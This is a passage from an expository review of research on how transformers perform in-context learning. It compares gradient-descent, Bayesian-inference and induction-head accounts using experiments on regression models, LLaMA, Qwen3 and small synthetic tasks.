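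Suppose the prompt contains the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query is 3, and $\eta$ is 0.3. The first step sets $W$ to 0.15 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.5, so the prediction is 4.5. The second step uses the remaining errors, 0.5 and 1, to raise $W$ to 1.875. This brings the prediction to about 5.6, close to the correct answer of 6. A softmax head that only averaged the outputs in the prompt would predict a value between 2 and 4.

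Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax on random regression tasks, mostly with ten examples each. The layer performed as well as one gradient step with the best learning rate, including on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched a solution the researchers had written by hand. Models with more layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps and matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

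In these experiments, each token contained both an input and its output. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to merge each pair in the first layer and perform one gradient step in the second. Similarly, in an induction circuit, one layer links neighbouring tokens and another matches the query against the result. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

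The first gradient step could equally be called a loose form of induction, since it finds similar inputs and adds up their outputs. The two accounts differ at the second step, where gradient descent uses the remaining errors and induction would reuse the original outputs. Evidence that gradient descent is a separate mechanism therefore has to show that the model corrects these errors.

A single softmax head could not match a gradient step, though two heads can approximate the step if the model subtracts one head's output from the other's. Models with the softmax and the other standard parts of a transformer also matched gradient descent less closely.

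### Doubts about pretrained models

These results show what a transformer can learn to do if it trains only on regression problems. Language models learn from ordinary text, and Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the results don't carry over to them. They offer three kinds of evidence:

- **Order.** A gradient step on the average loss gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. The predictions of LLaMA-7B changed when the researchers reordered eight examples in its prompt. They changed more than when the researchers reordered the same examples during fine-tuning, even with methods that are somewhat sensitive to order.
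- **Predictions.** The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples it would otherwise see in its prompt. The ten most probable next tokens differed more between the fine-tuned and prompted models than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. With eight examples, fine-tuning gave 36–49% accuracy on four classification datasets. It needed 512 examples to reach 65–75%, which was comparable to prompting with far fewer.
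- **Weights.** In the hand-written solution, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero for a model with LLaMA's dimensions. The real matrices are much less sparse.

The argument from weights is the weakest, because many sets of weights can implement the same gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the weight matrices have to match their solution. The argument from order rules out exact equivalence with a gradient step on the average loss. But attention can depend on position, so a model could still take an approximate step that counts recent examples more heavily.

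The fine-tuning comparison counts against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as training the whole model. It is less informative about the narrower claim that a prompt has the same effect as fitting a small linear model to LLaMA's internal vectors. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer and again found a gap, but they couldn't test every possible internal model. They call the equivalence between prompting and training an open hypothesis. So far, it has strong support in small models trained on regression and little in language models.

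### Inferring a familiar task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) noted that the sentences of a document share a hidden pattern, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict such text well. A few-shot prompt could then work because its examples also share a concept that the model can infer.

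If $\theta$ is a concept, an ideal predictor averages over all the concepts the prompt might reflect:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

A model might be given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". If the only two possible concepts are nationality and occupation, both equally likely in advance, and each example is four times as probable under nationality, then the odds favor nationality 16 to 1 after two examples. A third example would raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The model then answers "Polish", which it recalls from training, using the examples only to infer which kind of fact to recall.

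This gives a natural explanation of abstractive tasks. It also helps explain why random labels often do little harm, since inputs and format are evidence about the task too. Xie and colleagues proved that longer examples can reduce error for this reason. Their main theorem applies when each example provides enough evidence to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

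Latent-task inference was tested on GINC, an artificial dataset with five concepts, where models predicted better as the prompt contained more examples. Models trained on text with only one concept, or on text with random transitions between tokens, lacked this ability. In one version, an LSTM with 28 million parameters reached 96% accuracy, compared with 60% for a transformer of similar size and 85% for one with 115 million. LSTMs have no attention heads, so latent-task inference does not require induction heads.

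The models failed on concepts absent from training, as one would expect if they were recognising tasks. But Pan and colleagues found that large language models can also learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. The Bayesian account can accommodate this by adding a concept such as "use whatever mapping this text uses". It then covers every case, but predicts little unless it also specifies the prior probability of each mapping.

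Later researchers have extended the Bayesian account. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on classes of functions they had not seen in training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a Bayesian model to describe both prompting and steering in large language models. Steering changes a model's behavior by intervening on its internal vectors. Work of this kind describes what models predict but does not identify which components produce the predictions.

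### Information stored at the labels

A third group of accounts describes how information moves through the model. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT2-XL and GPT-J classify texts. They estimated the importance of each attention weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss. In early layers, the important connections ran from each example's text to its label. In later layers, they ran from the labels to the last token, where the model gives its answer.

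To test the first stage, they stopped label tokens from attending to any earlier text in five layers at a time. The model's answers changed considerably when these were the first five layers, but hardly at all when they were the last five. Isolating random other words also had little effect. For the second stage, they showed that attention to a label in later layers predicts the model's answer well, with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could also replace the examples with vectors saved mainly from the label positions, with a small loss of accuracy.

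*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) adds detail from Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It describes three steps:

1. The model encodes the text of each example at the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:".
2. Attention heads copy this encoding to the label token.
3. At the end of the prompt, other heads look for labels whose stored encoding resembles the new text, and copy those labels.

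The second and third steps form an induction circuit. The copying in step 2 happened whether the label was right or wrong, and it also happened between neighbouring tokens in general, as expected of previous-token heads. This account is therefore a version of the looser induction hypothesis, in which $A^*$ and $A$ are encoded sentences and $B$ is a label. Disabling the steps greatly reduced performance, although the researchers also found other ways the model reached the answer.

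The first step, representing what each example means, is not induction and may be the hardest part. "The soup was cold" and "The waiter was rude" share only the words "the" and "was", so they match only if the model has already represented both as complaints. In that case, induction heads make the final comparison, but the rest of the model determines what counts as similar.

### Several accounts tested in the same models

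In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for praise and "bar" for complaints. They made pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, then moved internal activity from one prompt to the other to see what changed the answer.

When they swapped the two labels, the effect came through the values at the label tokens, which determine what a head copies. When they changed the class of an example's sentence, the effect came through the keys, which determine where a head attends. A label token therefore stores the label and the class of the preceding sentence so that heads can read them separately, as the induction circuit requires. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers write the class to the label token. About 90 heads in later layers match that class to the class of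 the new sentence and copy the label.

Gao and Gao describe these later heads as induction heads that match on a class. Twenty of them accounted for about 60% of the effect of changing an example's class in Qwen3-4B, about half of it in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3. The researchers found the same types of head in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The lookup also depends on exact repetition of the labels, even when the sentences share no words. With one example per class, Qwen3-4B chose the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 96% with six. Sixteen early heads detect that a label has occurred before, and this signal helps shift the later heads' attention from the first token of the prompt towards the labels.

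Heads chosen by a standard induction test had a different role. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 16 highest-scoring heads kept other heads' attention on the first token, and removing them increased the model's preference for the correct label by about a nat. Crosbie and Shutova found the opposite in Llama-3-8B, where removing the top prefix-matching heads greatly reduced accuracy with arbitrary labels. The models and prompts differed, so both results may be right. But together the results make it risky to infer from the literal induction test which heads perform the looser matching.

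Gao and Gao report no step that resembles a gradient update. But the formula above shows that a first gradient step from zero is itself a kind of lookup, so their result is better evidence against repeated error correction than against the simplest form of gradient descent.

Their experiment with meaningful labels is relevant to latent-task inference. They gave Qwen3-4B labels such as "animal" and "food", first in their normal roles and then swapped. The model favored the label that fit the examples by 5.40 nats with the normal labels and by 0.35 nats with the swapped ones. The average of these figures, about 2.9 nats, is the part of the preference that follows the examples, and half their difference, about 2.5 nats, is the part that follows the meanings of the words.

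The lookup circuit produces the first part but not the second. Removing most of the MLPs reduced performance by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary ones, so MLPs seem to contribute much of the second part. A single answer can thus depend about equally on induction-like matching and knowledge from training. The task had only two labels, both in the prompt, so the study doesn't cover abstractive tasks.

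### When copying cannot give the answer

The accounts truly conflict on abstractive tasks, where the answer does not appear in the prompt. A model that has inferred the task can recall an answer such as "Polish", but no head can copy it from the prompt, however loosely the head matches earlier tokens.

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this problem with 64 kinds of item, 32 labels and three tasks that each assigned the labels differently. A prompt showed four items with their labels under one task, then a fifth item to label. The examples were not deliberately chosen to include the fifth item, so the model had to remember all three sets of labels and work out which one applied.

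The model had two attention layers followed by an MLP. Its accuracy rose in three stages, and its attention patterns changed at the same points in training.

| Accuracy | What the model used |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | The new item alone |
| About 75% | The new item and the labels, without their pairing |
| 100% | The new item and the complete pairs |

A simpler case shows how labels can help even without their items. Suppose there are only two tasks, each label belongs to one item in each task, and no item occurs twice in a prompt. If "plum" is "foo" in one task and "bar" in the other, and another item in the prompt has the label "foo", then the answer for "plum" must be "bar". With $K$ kinds of item and four examples, the chance that the examples rule out the wrong label in this way is $4/(K-1)$. For nine kinds it is 50%, so a model that guesses between the two labels in the remaining cases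 would be right 75% of the time.

Minegishi and colleagues connect this middle stage, which resembles the task recognition of Pan and colleagues, to large models' success with random labels.

The final circuit begins like an induction circuit. The first layer merges each item with its label, and the second reads the merged pairs. Because the answer usually can't be copied from the examples, the MLP then combines what the attention layers have gathered to produce the label. When the researchers used only one task and always included the new item among the examples, the same kind of model formed an ordinary induction head.

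Part of the induction circuit may therefore matter for abstractive tasks even if copying doesn't. This would fit Şahin and colleagues' finding that their ordinary model lost nearly all its abstractive accuracy without its two strongest previous-token heads. However, a model that has to choose among three memorised tasks is very different from a language model.

### Steps carried out by MLPs

Late MLPs matter more in some models than in others. Gao and Gao found that in Qwen3-4B, about 40% of the effect of the heads that read the labels reached the answer through late MLPs. Later attention heads passed on a quarter to a third, and the rest went directly to the logits. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocking the late layers' response removed none of the effect.

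The induction account is compatible with an MLP that only strengthens a copied label, but not with one that recalls "Polish", because then the head has supplied the task and the MLP the answer. Ablation can't distinguish these cases, since removing the head would cause a failure in both. The function-vector experiments of Todd and colleagues are more informative because, with the vector inserted, the model answered a new question instead of repeating an old answer.

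### Strategies that compete and share parts

A model may also change mechanisms during training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers that first learned to rely on the examples in their context and later shifted to a strategy that relied more on their weights. The two strategies competed, but they also shared parts, so learning one could help the model learn the other. The researchers call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition" and describe it with a small mathematical model.

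According to the model, changing the data could remove the second strategy's long-run advantage. In-context learning persisted when the researchers made the examples in the context match the one in the question. This condition also suits an induction head best, because the item it has to find is identical to the one in the question.

Ablations are harder to interpret when mechanisms share parts, just as they are when one head has two functions. Results also depend on when in training a model is tested. If Minegishi and colleagues had examined their model only at 75% accuracy, they would have concluded that it does not use the pairing between items and labels.
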